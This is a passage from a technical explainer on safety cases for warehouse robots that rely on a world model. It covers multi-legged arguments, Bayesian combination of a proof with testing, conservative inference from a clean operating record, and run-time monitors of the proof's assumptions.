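Everything in the warehouse case so far depends on one world model. Besides improving that model, the company can look for a separate argument for the same top-level claim, that the probability of a robot hitting a person is at most 1 in 10,000 per shift. If the second argument holds even when the world model is wrong, an error in the model no longer leaves the claim unsupported. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and each leg has its own evidence and assumptions. A second leg differs from a second safeguard, such as an emergency stop, because it gives the assessor another reason to believe collisions are rare rather than making them rarer.

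### Defence and nuclear practice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) set requirements for safety-related software in defence equipment. Under the standard, one line of argument could be a logical proof and the other a probabilistic claim based on statistical analysis. The standard became obsolete in 2005 but remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) gives the reasons for reissuing it.

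The nuclear industry has used the same idea. The safety case for the software at Sizewell B had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about the finished system. British inspectors still look for two legs. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a company must first show "production excellence", meaning that it developed and tested the software to a high standard. People independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably with methods unlike the supplier's. If one leg is stronger, inspectors may ask less of the other, but both have to be sound.

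Regulators elsewhere also combine different kinds of evidence. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a consensus among organisations from nine countries, bases a safety demonstration on evidence about the product, the development process and the staff. The task force considers that its positions also apply to robotics and AI in nuclear plants.

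Engineers had used multi-legged arguments for years without a theory of how much they help. Bloomfield and Littlewood made a first attempt at one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), an updated version of a 2003 conference paper.

### Why engineers pair a proof with tests

A second line of argument can make up for doubtful assumptions or limited evidence in the first. A proof about software provides conclusive evidence, but it assumes that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. Statistical testing can reveal errors in that specification, because testers run the system on randomly chosen demands and judge the results against the engineering requirements. However, they can never run enough tests to show that the system will not fail, and they have to assume that the test demands resemble real ones.

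More tests cannot remove the doubt about that assumption, just as more braking trials could not remove the doubt about errors outside the model's family. A proof can help, as Bloomfield and Littlewood show. Let α be the doubt that remains after the tests if the assumptions of the testing leg are true. With both legs, there are three possibilities:

1. The proof's assumptions are true, so the claim is true.
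2. The proof's assumptions are false but those of the testing leg are true, so the doubt is α.
3. Both sets of assumptions are false, and the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false.

Suppose α is 10%, the doubt about each set of assumptions is also 10%, and the two sets are independent. The total doubt is then 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01, or 1.9%. Together, the two legs give 98.1% confidence, compared with 90% for the proof alone and 81% for the tests alone.

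Testing can also undermine the argument from the proof. If the proof rules out a certain kind of failure and a tester sees one, only the argument from testing is left. That may still be enough to support the safety claim. About 4,600 tests without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, and so does a test run with one failure and 6,635 successes.

Direct testing is harder at the warehouse's target. According to ONR, showing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests with no failures. If each shift counts as one test and the warehouse runs three shifts a day, that would take 42 years. The engineers would probably stage thousands of encounters between robots and moving dummies instead, but they would then also have to assume that the staged encounters resemble real ones.

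### Multiplying the doubts

Suppose the argument based on the proof leaves 5% doubt about the top-level claim, and a second argument based on field trials leaves 10%. If the two arguments are independent, both will be wrong in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of cases. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the product of doubts, and here it gives 99.5% confidence. By contrast, when several assumptions must all hold, an assessor multiplies the confidences in them, so each uncertain assumption lowers the result.

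The rule assumes that the two legs are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat this assumption as a sideclaim with its own confidence. If the assessor is 90% confident that the legs are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. They take this as a sign that a second leg adds little when its independence is in doubt.

The 89.5% figure is too low to use as an estimate, since the proof leg alone gave 95%. The claim can still be true if the legs share some errors. In the worst case, the trials mislead the assessor whenever the proof does, and confidence stays at the proof's 95%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The 89.5% is best read as the confidence that the claim is true *and* that the assessor has calculated it correctly.

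When nobody knows how the legs are related, the probabilities still set limits:

| How the errors in the two legs are related | Doubt with both legs |
|---|---|
| The legs are never wrong together | 0% |
| They are independent | 0.5% |
| The trials mislead whenever the proof does | 5% |

The range of possible combined confidence is wider when the two arguments are weak. With 49% confidence in each, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

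The independence of two lines of argument is hard to defend. Bloomfield and Littlewood argue that an assessor who discovers a false assumption in one line should usually become less confident in the other, because the discovery suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well. They also point out that the overconfident physicists in Henrion and Fischhoff's paper belonged to a worldwide community whose members reviewed and repeated one another's work for more than a century.

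### A model of two legs with a common source

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out one case in detail. An assessor wants to know whether a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and has a proof and a series of tests. The model has five main variables:

- The formal specification is correct or incorrect.
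- The system has a true probability of failure on demand, which nobody knows and which may be zero.
- The test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether the system passed a test, is correct or incorrect.
- Verification against the specification succeeds or fails.
- The tests show some failures or none.

A Bayesian network connects the verification and testing legs of the argument. The specification influences the system, the oracle and the verification result. The true failure probability influences both the verification result and the test result, and the oracle also influences the test result. An error in the specification can therefore affect both legs.

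Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that every system passes verification if the specification is incorrect, and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure, however often the system fails. They also made an optimistic assumption, which they call unrealistic, that the test demands perfectly represent real use.

In their main examples, verification succeeds and the system passes all 4,602 tests. They chose this number because it would give 99% confidence in the claim if there were no proof, the oracle were certain to be correct, and the assessor started with a uniform prior.

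In the simplest version, verification never makes a mistake when the specification is correct. The assessor has 20% doubt about the specification and believes that half of the systems built to a correct specification are perfect, compared with a fifth of those built to an incorrect one. The other systems have an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 37% of them are worse than that. This gives four groups:

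1. The specification is correct and the system is perfect (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40). These systems pass everything.
2. The specification is correct and the system is imperfect (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40). Verification rejects these.
3. The specification is incorrect but the system is perfect (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). These pass everything.
4. The specification is incorrect and the system is imperfect (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). These pass verification, and the oracle determines what happens in the tests.

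If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the whole fourth group passes the tests. About 37% of that group, or 0.059, violates the claim. A total of 0.60 passes both legs, so the doubt is 0.059 / 0.60, or 0.098. The tests therefore don't reduce the doubt left by the proof alone.

If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, only 18% of the fourth group passes all 4,602 tests, and almost all of the systems that pass are reliable enough to satisfy the claim. Those that pass but violate the claim make up about 0.0001 of the original total, and the doubt falls to 0.00022.

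With the same proof and tests, a 20% doubt about the specification can therefore leave a doubt of 0.00022 or one more than 400 times as large, 0.098. If the oracle is wrong in a fifth of the cases where the specification is wrong, the doubt is about 0.024.

Littlewood and Wright then allowed verification to make mistakes. Two of their examples are:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
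| Specification wrong | 35% | 20% |
| Oracle wrong | 50% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 17.5% | 4% |
| Doubt with the proof alone | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Doubt with the tests alone | 0.12 | 0.074 |
| Doubt with both | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| Product of the two separate doubts | 0.014 | 0.009 |

In the first example, adding a second line of argument removes almost two thirds of the doubt. In the second example, adding the proof to the tests hardly increases confidence, and it slightly reduces confidence when the errors coincide even more often.

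The first example is a special case because its printed probabilities imply that the specification and the oracle are wrong together less often than chance would suggest, although Littlewood and Wright give a positive covariance between them. If each were wrong as often as before, but both were wrong together in 25% of cases, their formula would give a combined doubt of about 0.09, and the second leg would remove only about a quarter of the doubt. An assessor who wants to quote the larger reduction should have a reason to think that an error in one leg is less likely when there is an error in the other.

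Multiplying the doubts gives too low a figure in both examples, by factors of about three and seven. Shared errors explain only part of this. The assessor was about 80% confident in the claim before seeing any results, and each leg's separate doubt includes that initial confidence, so multiplying the doubts counts it twice. The warehouse figures have the same problem if the assessor started at 80% confidence and would have reached 95% with the proof alone or 90% with the trials alone. Even if the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, Bayes' rule then gives a combined doubt of 2.3%, not the 0.5% obtained by multiplying.

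### When good results lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also looked for beliefs under which a good result makes an assessor less confident. In one example, the assessor starts with 99.6% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and confidence falls to 66.8%. The calculation works as follows:

1. The assessor expected the system to be acceptable but imperfect. If the specification is correct, an imperfect system fails on about 1 in 2,500 demands on average, which would mean about seven failures in 17,921 tests.
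2. With a correct oracle, the probability of seeing no failures at all is therefore only 0.66%. With an incorrect oracle, it is 100%.
3. The assessor's initial doubt about the oracle was 0.57%. Bayes' rule raises it to about 47%.
4. The assessor believes that an incorrect oracle usually comes with an incorrect specification, and that a system built to an incorrect specification fails on about a third of demands. Doubt about the specification rises from 0.4% to 33%, and confidence in the claim falls by almost as much.

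A successful proof can also lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. The assessor in this example believes that fewer than 1% of systems built to a correct specification are perfect, and that imperfect systems almost never pass verification. The assessor therefore doesn't expect the proof to succeed, and an incorrect specification would explain why it did. The proof raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

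Littlewood and Wright found no example in which clean tests reduce the confidence that a proof already provides, and they suspect their model does not allow one. But the tests may add almost nothing. In one case, 19,921 clean tests would have raised confidence from 59% to 71% on their own, but when added to a proof, they raised it from about 67% by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Passing a test also cannot lower confidence that a system is perfect. A perfect system always passes, so the probability that a system is perfect, given that it passed, is P(perfect) / P(pass). Since P(pass) is at most 1, this is never below P(perfect).

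It isn't clear how often real assessors hold beliefs that lead to these reversals. Littlewood and Wright take no position, and concede that some of their numbers look unrealistic, such as near certainty that a specification is correct. But the reasoning in the first example is familiar, since people suspect a smoke alarm is broken when it stays silent while toast burns. An assessor should worry when a record is much cleaner than even a good system would produce and the fault that would explain it also makes the system more dangerous.

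Before the trials, engineers can write down how many failures or near misses they expect. If they expect 30 near misses and the equipment records none, they should check the equipment before treating the result as evidence of safety. In the warehouse, they could push a dummy into a robot's path at a distance that guarantees a near miss and check whether the equipment records it.

A surprising proof of safety warrants equal care, since a planner that searches long enough may find a route that appears safe only because of an error in the model.

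### Second legs for a world model

Littlewood and Wright studied software specifications, so applying their results to world models is an analogy. The world model corresponds to the specification, because the planner uses the model to choose its routes and the verifier uses the same model to check the planner. If the model contains an error, the planner can be dangerous and still pass verification. The oracle corresponds to whatever decides whether a trial went well. The analogy is weakest where Littlewood and Wright assume that tests are perfectly representative. Warehouse trials can mislead an assessor if someone misjudges the outcome, but also if the engineers run them in the wrong conditions.

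What matters most is how often the second leg would mislead the assessor in cases where the world model is inadequate. Call this share *x*. As in Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculation, leave the 5% doubt about the model as it is. If the second leg is sound, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per shift, and if both legs are wrong, it is 1%. The limit on the total risk is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × [(1 − *x*) × 0.0001 + *x* × 0.01].

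| Share of model errors that also mislead the second leg | Collision risk per shift |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000006 |
| 10% | 0.000055 |
| 19% | 0.0001 (the target) |
| 50% | 0.00025 |
| 100% | 0.0005 |

The second line of argument therefore doesn't have to be independent of the first. With 10% doubt, an independent one would reduce the risk to about half the target, but one that misleads the assessor in nearly one in five of the relevant cases would still meet the target.

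Tests in a simulator built on the same world model belong near the bottom of the table. A million simulated shifts without a collision may show that the programmers implemented the planner correctly, and a collision could reveal a mistake in the proof. But the simulated floor has the grip specified in the model, so the robots will stop in time in the simulator even if they slide on the real strip by the loading doors.

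Field trials share fewer errors with the proof, since real floors and real people don't depend on the model. Engineers are most likely to overlook errors that the proof shares with the trial's measurements. If they count near misses from the robots' own sensor logs, dust that blinds the sensors will both cause near misses and keep them out of the logs. The trial will then undercount near misses in exactly the conditions where the model is wrong. Separate cameras on the ceiling would help, as long as the dust doesn't blind them too.

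A second team could build its own world model from its own measurements, and the verifier could check the planner against both models. The teams are unlikely to make the same calculation error, but they may well make the same mistake about human behaviour or rely on the same outdated floor plan. If both teams train their models on the same recordings, neither model will capture what is missing from them.

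A physical limit on the robots' speed can support a safety argument that relies on very little of the world model. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, about as slippery as ice, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs about 2 metres to stop. If its motors cannot drive it faster than 0.3 metres per second, it needs less than 5 centimetres. An assessor can check this with a textbook formula and a speed measurement, without knowing the slip rate or whether the floor is wet. The argument still assumes that the sensors notice people, so it protects against errors about braking but not about dust.

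Bloomfield and Littlewood discuss choosing a second leg in this way, to avoid the known weaknesses of the first. Designers of backup software have tried something similar, but claims that their versions fail together less often than they would by chance usually meet with justified suspicion. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that engineers might understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of systems, but they expect that a leg with weaker assumptions will normally need more evidence to reach the same confidence. A speed limit of 0.3 metres per second would also slow the company's deliveries.

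### Looking for shared assumptions

The assessor can start with the list of ways in which the world model might be wrong, and ask whether each error would also mislead the second leg. For the invented breakdown of the warehouse's 5% doubt, the answers might be:

| Error in the world model | Doubt | Contribution to risk | Simulator on the same model | Trials on dry days | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
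| Slip rate a little above 2% | 1.7% | 0.0000002 | misled | sound | sound |
| Sensors miss people in dust | 2.5% | 0.0001 | misled | sound | misled |
| Robots cannot stop on the wet strip | 0.8% | 0.0004 | misled | misled | sound |

This assumes that the dry-day trials include dusty shifts and use separate cameras.

The trials share 0.8 percentage points of the 5% doubt, or 16% of it, which is below the limit of 19%. But the risk would be about 0.0004, four times the target, because the 19% limit assumed a collision risk of 1% when both legs are wrong, and the risk on the wet strip is 5%. The speed limit shares half of the doubt but leaves a risk of only about 0.0001. An assessor should therefore add up the risk from the errors that two legs share, not just their probability. The company could also use both the trials and the speed limit, since no error in the table affects both.

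Such a table includes only errors that somebody has thought of. Shared errors that nobody has thought of often have a common source, so the assessor can also compare where the two legs came from. Hobbs and colleagues labelled evidence with the people and equipment behind it to find single points of weakness, and the same labels would show what two legs have in common. ONR requires companies that claim very high reliability from diverse software to show that they used dissimilar means in every aspect of the system and its production, including the design, programming language, support software and all staff. Any exception reduces the reliability they can claim. For a world model, the assessor would add site surveys, training data, simulation software and measuring instruments to the list.

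Planting errors gives a rough estimate of *x*. An engineer secretly plants an error in a copy of the world model, for example by shortening the braking distances by a fifth or removing the forklifts, and lets the planner choose routes with it. The team for the second leg then assesses those routes, with dummies in place of people. If the team misses 2 errors out of 20, a uniform prior gives a 3 in 22 chance, or about 14%, that it will miss the next one. That would be low enough for the warehouse only if real errors resemble the planted ones. Engineers can plant only errors that someone can imagine, and the team may be better at finding those than errors nobody imagined.

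When the second leg finds a real error in the model, the modellers should correct it and look for others. ONR tells inspectors that if the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the company must re-examine how it produced the system, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the checks. If trials in the rain show that the robots slide on the strip by the loading doors, the modellers can add a wet strip to the model, and the verifier can produce a new proof. But the assessor has also learned that the modellers overlooked something important about the floor, and should trust their other assumptions less until someone has checked them.

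## Updating on operating experience and run-time monitoring

Once the warehouse robots are running, each shift without a collision is evidence about the world model. Such a shift is more likely if the model is adequate than if it is not, so a clean record should reduce the 5% doubt. Suppose the robots complete 300 shifts without hitting anyone, which takes 100 days at three shifts a day. Bayes' rule then gives the new doubt:

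1. If the model is adequate, the collision risk is at most 1 in 1,000,000 per shift, so the chance of 300 clean shifts is at least 99.97%.
2. If the model is inadequate, the risk is 1% per shift, and the chance of 300 clean shifts is 0.99^300, or 4.9%.
3. Weighting these chances by the original confidence and doubt gives 0.95 × 0.9997 = 0.9497 and 0.05 × 0.049 = 0.00245.
4. The new doubt is 0.00245 / (0.9497 + 0.00245), or about 0.26%.

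The risk on the next shift is now 0.0026 × 0.01 + 0.9974 × 0.000001, or about 0.000027. That is about a quarter of the target of 1 in 10,000, down from five times the target at the start. The risk reached the target after 166 clean shifts.

Without the proof, an assessor who knew nothing about the planner and started from a uniform prior would predict a risk of 1/302, or about 0.0033, after the same 300 clean shifts. They would need 9,998 clean shifts, or about nine years, to reach the target. The proof helps because it leaves only two possibilities, a tiny risk and a risk of about 1%, and a few hundred shifts are enough to distinguish them. An assessor without the proof also has to rule out every risk in between, such as 1 in 1,000.

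This calculation assumes that the risk is exactly 1% if the model is inadequate. That assumption is hard to defend, and the assessor can update without it.

### Confidence that a system will never fail

The method is easiest to follow when the proved bound is zero. The assessor then has some confidence that the system will never fail in its stated use, and specialists call this confidence the system's probability of perfection. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and note that nobody can be certain of it.

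Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give two reasons for estimating the probability that a system is perfect. First, a perfect system never fails, so this probability is a lower limit on the chance of completing a whole working life without an accident. For a life of 10,000 demands, an engineer who wants 90% confidence that there will be no accident could try to show either that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand or that the system has a 90% probability of being perfect. Second, a claim of perfection still holds if the frequency of each kind of demand changes, provided that the range of demands and the required responses stay the same.

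Experts may also find this belief easier to justify. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable saying that a system is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that its designers may have got it completely right than saying that it is too complex to be free of faults but has an extremely small probability of failure.

The number could come from the developers' record with similar products, which Zhao and colleagues used in a later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*. It could also come from the share of faults that a verification method is known to catch. Evidence of either kind is scarce. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that engineers expect critical software to show neither faults after construction nor failures in use, so nobody can judge a safety standard by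 counting the faults or failures it prevents. Rushby proposed experiments to test the theory instead.

### The worst case after a clean record

Suppose an assessor has confidence P that a system never fails, and can't say how bad it is otherwise. The system has handled *t* demands without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo find the lowest chance, consistent with these beliefs, that it will handle *s* more:

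1. If the failure probability is *q*, the chance of *t* clean demands is (1 − *q*)^*t*. The remaining belief, 1 − P, is spread over values of *q* above zero in some unknown way. Write A(*t*) for the average of (1 − *q*)^*t* over that spread.
2. By Bayes' rule, the chance of *s* more clean demands is [P + (1 − P) × A(*t* + *s*)] / [P + (1 − P) × A(*t*)].
3. Now replace the whole spread with one value of *q*, chosen so that (1 − *q*)^*t* equals A(*t*). The denominator stays the same. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, shows that the numerator falls or stays the same. The worst case therefore always puts all the remaining belief on a single value.
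4. The chance of *s* more clean demands is then [P + (1 − P)(1 − *q*)^(*t* + *s*)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − *q*)^*t*].
5. If *q* were 1, a single clean demand would rule it out. If *q* were almost 0, the system would hardly ever fail. The prediction is close to 100% at both extremes, so its lowest value lies somewhere between them, and a computer can find it.

This method is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates which prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the worst prediction. The assessor does not have to believe that prior. The prediction shows how bad things could be, given the assessor's stated beliefs and the evidence they have seen.

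The result depends only on P and on how far ahead the assessor looks compared with the length of the record:

| Confidence that the system never fails | As many demands again | Ten times as many | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95% |

Each entry is the worst-case chance of no failure. Even 50% confidence in perfection gives a useful prediction over a period as long as the record. Over much longer periods the prediction drops back towards P, because an imperfect system may fail so rarely that the record provides almost no evidence about it.

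Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the subjective confidence from an assurance case as a prior. Combining it with evidence from failure-free testing or early operation gives a worst-case estimate of long-term reliability.

### A proved bound above zero

The warehouse proof allows a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per shift, so the assessor can't claim perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo faced a similar difficulty, since even a product with a long clean history might have a tiny failure probability. Their solution was to move the assessor's confidence from zero to a small value above it. For a proved bound *y*, confidence *c* in the model, doubt *d* and *n* clean shifts, the risk on the next shift is

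[*c* × *y*(1 − *y*)^*n* + *d* × *q*(1 − *q*)^*n*] / [*c* × (1 − *y*)^*n* + *d* × (1 − *q*)^*n*].

Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst case again puts all the doubt on one value of *q*. With 5% doubt and 300 clean shifts, that value is 0.34%, and the risk is at most 0.000064. This value is the worst because with a larger *q*, a collision would probably have happened by now, and a smaller *q* would add less risk. The worst value is roughly 1/*n*, so it shrinks as the record grows.

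| What the assessor relies on | Risk on the first shift | Risk after 300 clean shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, 5% doubt, 1% risk if the model is inadequate | 0.0005 | 0.000027 |
| Proof, 5% doubt, unknown risk if the model is inadequate | 0.05 | 0.000064 |
| No proof, uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.0033 |

Not knowing how bad an inadequate model would be makes the estimated risk a hundred times higher before the first shift, but less than three times higher after 300 clean shifts. The worst-case rule, which seemed useless with prior beliefs alone, becomes practical after modest experience, and the warehouse would meet its target after 192 clean shifts.

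Bishop and colleagues found the same pattern in their own example. An expert who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.0005 must initially assume it could be 0.0105, but only 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. The bound never falls below 0.0005, however many demands succeed, unless the expert also assigns some probability to lower values. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2023) drew a realistic assessment of risk as a curve that starts well above the "proved" probability and approaches it as safe operation accumulates. For the warehouse, this lower limit is not a problem because it is a hundred times lower than the target.

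### Two ways to misuse the result

The figure of 0.000064 applies only to the next shift. If an assessor used it for each of the next 3,000 shifts and treated them as independent, they would calculate about a 17% chance of a collision, whereas the correct worst case is about 4%. Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one question is generally not conservative for another, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each question.

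Assessors also sometimes use a uniform prior for the bad case because it looks cautious. It implies that an inadequate model would cause a collision on half of all shifts. Strigini and Povyakalo call this caution deceptive, because a few clean shifts rule out a system that bad, and confidence then rises much too quickly. With 5% doubt spread uniformly, the model risk after 300 clean shifts would be about 0.0000006, a hundredth of the worst-case figure.

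A uniform prior has the same fault when there is no proof. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the worst-case problem for any number of stated beliefs, with or without observed failures. Their intended applications include protection functions in autonomous vehicles and nuclear safety systems. In one example, an engineer with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be about 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. An assessor who accepts only two or three facts about that prior, such as the chance it gives to a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, needs about 39,000 to 47,000 for the same confidence. The figure of 0.0033 for an unproved planner is therefore optimistic unless the assessor can justify the whole uniform prior.

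### After a collision

If a robot hits someone on its 300th shift, after 299 without a collision, the probability that the model is inadequate rises from about 0.26% to 96%. If the model were adequate, the chance of a collision on any given shift would be one in a million, so an inadequate model is a much more likely explanation. If the claim is that a system never fails, a single failure reduces the probability that the claim is true to zero.

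Strigini and Povyakalo expect some readers to find this fragile, but they regard it as an advantage. When a product reputed to be almost free of design faults fails, people normally withdraw it and look for the cause. They may show that the design was not to blame, or that the fault is rare enough to tolerate. Otherwise they correct the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior.

Salako and Muhammad recall an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The company will be tempted instead to correct the model and start counting again from zero. In the comparison above, keeping one failure in the record raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior. With some stated beliefs, no amount of later success is enough. This treatment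 may be too harsh if engineers have found a wet strip and closed it, but it is a useful check on a company that corrects its model after every accident and expects full confidence each time.

### Which doubts a clean record removes

The 1% risk under an inadequate model is an average over different errors, and a clean record does not affect them equally. For the invented breakdown of the 5% doubt, 300 clean shifts have this effect:

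| How the model is wrong | Collision risk per shift if so | Doubt before | Doubt after | Contribution to risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip rate a little above 2% | 0.001% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0000002 |
| Sensors miss people in dust | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.00003 |
| Robots cannot stop on the wet strip | 5% | 0.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Total | | 5% | 2.5% | 0.00003 |

Total doubt only halves, but the risk falls by a factor of about 16, because operating experience first rules out the most dangerous errors, which would have appeared soonest.

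That is true only if the robots met the conditions in which the model is wrong. If the 300 shifts fell in a dry summer, the strip by the loading doors was never wet, and the record doesn't show whether robots can stop on it when it is. The long-run risk would still be about 0.0004, four times the target. The method requires a record representative of future use, and the assessor should check this separately for each error on the list.

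**Conditions must also stay the same.** Suppose again that changes in the building have a 1 in 10,000 chance per shift of making the model inadequate. Old shifts then gradually lose their value as evidence. However long the clean record becomes, doubt levels off at about 1% and the risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is the warehouse's target.

**The system must also stay the same.** If engineers update the planner, the old operating record describes a different planner. They can prove the collision bound again, but the new planner may choose routes where the model has errors that the old routes avoided. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study labels such as "proven-in-use" and "stress-tested", which engineers apply when they use experience from one system or setting to support a claim about another. Evidence may still carry over in this way, but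 someone has to argue that the new combination of system and setting is at least as safe as the old one.

**Unreported failures weaken the evidence from operating experience.** If staff report only half of all collisions, 300 shifts without a report leave doubt at about 1.2% and the risk at about 0.00012, which misses the target. Staff may overlook light contact, or may not want to report a collision they think was their own fault.

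The calculation also treats shifts as independent for any given collision risk. Salako and Muhammad note that software failures often come in clusters, and that small departures from independence can significantly change the conservative result. Three hundred shifts with the same staff and the same stock on the racks may provide as much evidence as far fewer than 300 independent trials.

### Harms that allow no trial

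The company can gather this evidence only by running the robots among people while it still has 5% doubt. The chance of at least one collision during the first 300 shifts is about 4.8%. To lower that risk, the company could start with dummies or keep people out of the robots' area, but the assessor would need a reason to think these shifts resemble ordinary ones.

Some harms are unacceptable even once. If a system could cause a disaster that killed thousands of people, nobody could responsibly run it 300 times to see whether it does. Without any clean trials, a worst-case assessor can never show that the risk is lower than the doubt. A clean history doesn't help much either if the disaster would have left nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom found this flaw in the safety case for the RHIC collider.

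Assessors can study near misses and other smaller events that would precede a disaster. But they need a model of how these events lead to disaster, and experience can't test the last step of that model. Very demanding reliability targets are also hard to test through experience, though the problem is milder. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible. Conservative inference can help only if the assessor starts with strong beliefs, and those beliefs then largely determine the result.

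### Monitoring the model's assumptions

A monitor can detect that the model is wrong before a collision happens by measuring conditions that the proof makes assumptions about, such as how slippery the floor is or how much dust is in the air. If one of these assumptions fails, the robots can switch to a backup that assumes less, for example one that slows them to 0.3 metres per second.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a method for doing this with verified controllers. Many existing tools can detect unusual data, but an unusual camera image does not by itself show that a collision guarantee has lapsed. Their method makes the connection in three steps:

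1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is enough for safety.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption. It reports the probability that the assumption holds, given what the sensors have recorded so far. The engineers calibrate it on past runs, so that when it reports 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
3. They combine these probabilities into one figure for the whole guarantee, for example by multiplying them.

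The proof shows that the system is safe if the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least as high as the probability that they hold. The combined monitor's estimate for the assumptions can therefore also serve as an estimate for safety. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the monitor overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most some amount, it overstates the probability of safety by no more than that amount.

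The method was tested on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. In the first, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were within the range that the proof covered. The other checked whether the car moved as the model predicted, which it did not when the hill was steeper than the model assumed. In the second system, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In a third of the runs, one of its fins could get stuck, which violated the model of its movement.

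The table gives the chance that a monitor reports higher confidence in a randomly chosen safe case than in a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Position and sensor errors only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model of movement only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Both, weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Both, Bayesian estimate from joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

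Combining the monitors worked better than using either one alone. Multiplying their outputs worked better than averaging them, as expected when all the assumptions must hold. The Bayesian estimate did best on the underwater vehicle, but it needs recordings that show both monitors and both assumptions at once. Broken assumptions were also a good sign of danger in these systems, since when the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%.

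The results give less support for basing a safety claim on the reported confidence. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the multiplied confidences into ten bands, those in the worst band overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. They suggest that such monitors may be better for early warning than for final decisions about safety. More recent work, such as the 2026 paper on subjective logic, is about updating confidence in the safety argument itself while the system runs.

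### The effect of a monitor on the warehouse

Suppose a monitor and its backup avert 90% of the collisions that an inadequate model would cause. The model risk then falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005, and the total risk falls to about 0.000051, which meets the target before the robots have completed a shift. Monitoring would also help with harms for which no trial is possible.

Averting 90% of the harm is harder than detecting 90% of broken assumptions. The monitor has to warn early enough for the backup to help, and noticing a wet floor only when a robot starts to slide is too late. The backup must also be safe when the model is wrong. A command to stop, for example, is useless on a strip where the robots cannot stop. Broken assumptions also differ in how much harm they cause. In the invented breakdown, a monitor that handled dust perfectly but ignored the wet strip would avert only 20% of the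 model risk, although dust accounts for half of the doubt.

A monitor also makes a clean record weaker evidence that the model is adequate, because it prevents some of the collisions that would have exposed an inadequate one. With the monitor in place, an inadequate model causes a collision on only 0.1% of shifts, so it is quite likely to complete 300 clean shifts. Doubt about the model falls only to 3.8%. The risk of a collision per shift falls to about 0.000038, which is higher than the 0.000027 for robots that completed the same shifts without a monitor.

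Engineers can correct for this by recording the monitor's interventions as well as injuries. If they investigate every handover and find that none averted a collision, the 300 shifts are as informative as they were without a monitor. Doubt falls to 0.26%, and the risk to about 0.000004.

### A second channel that may be perfect

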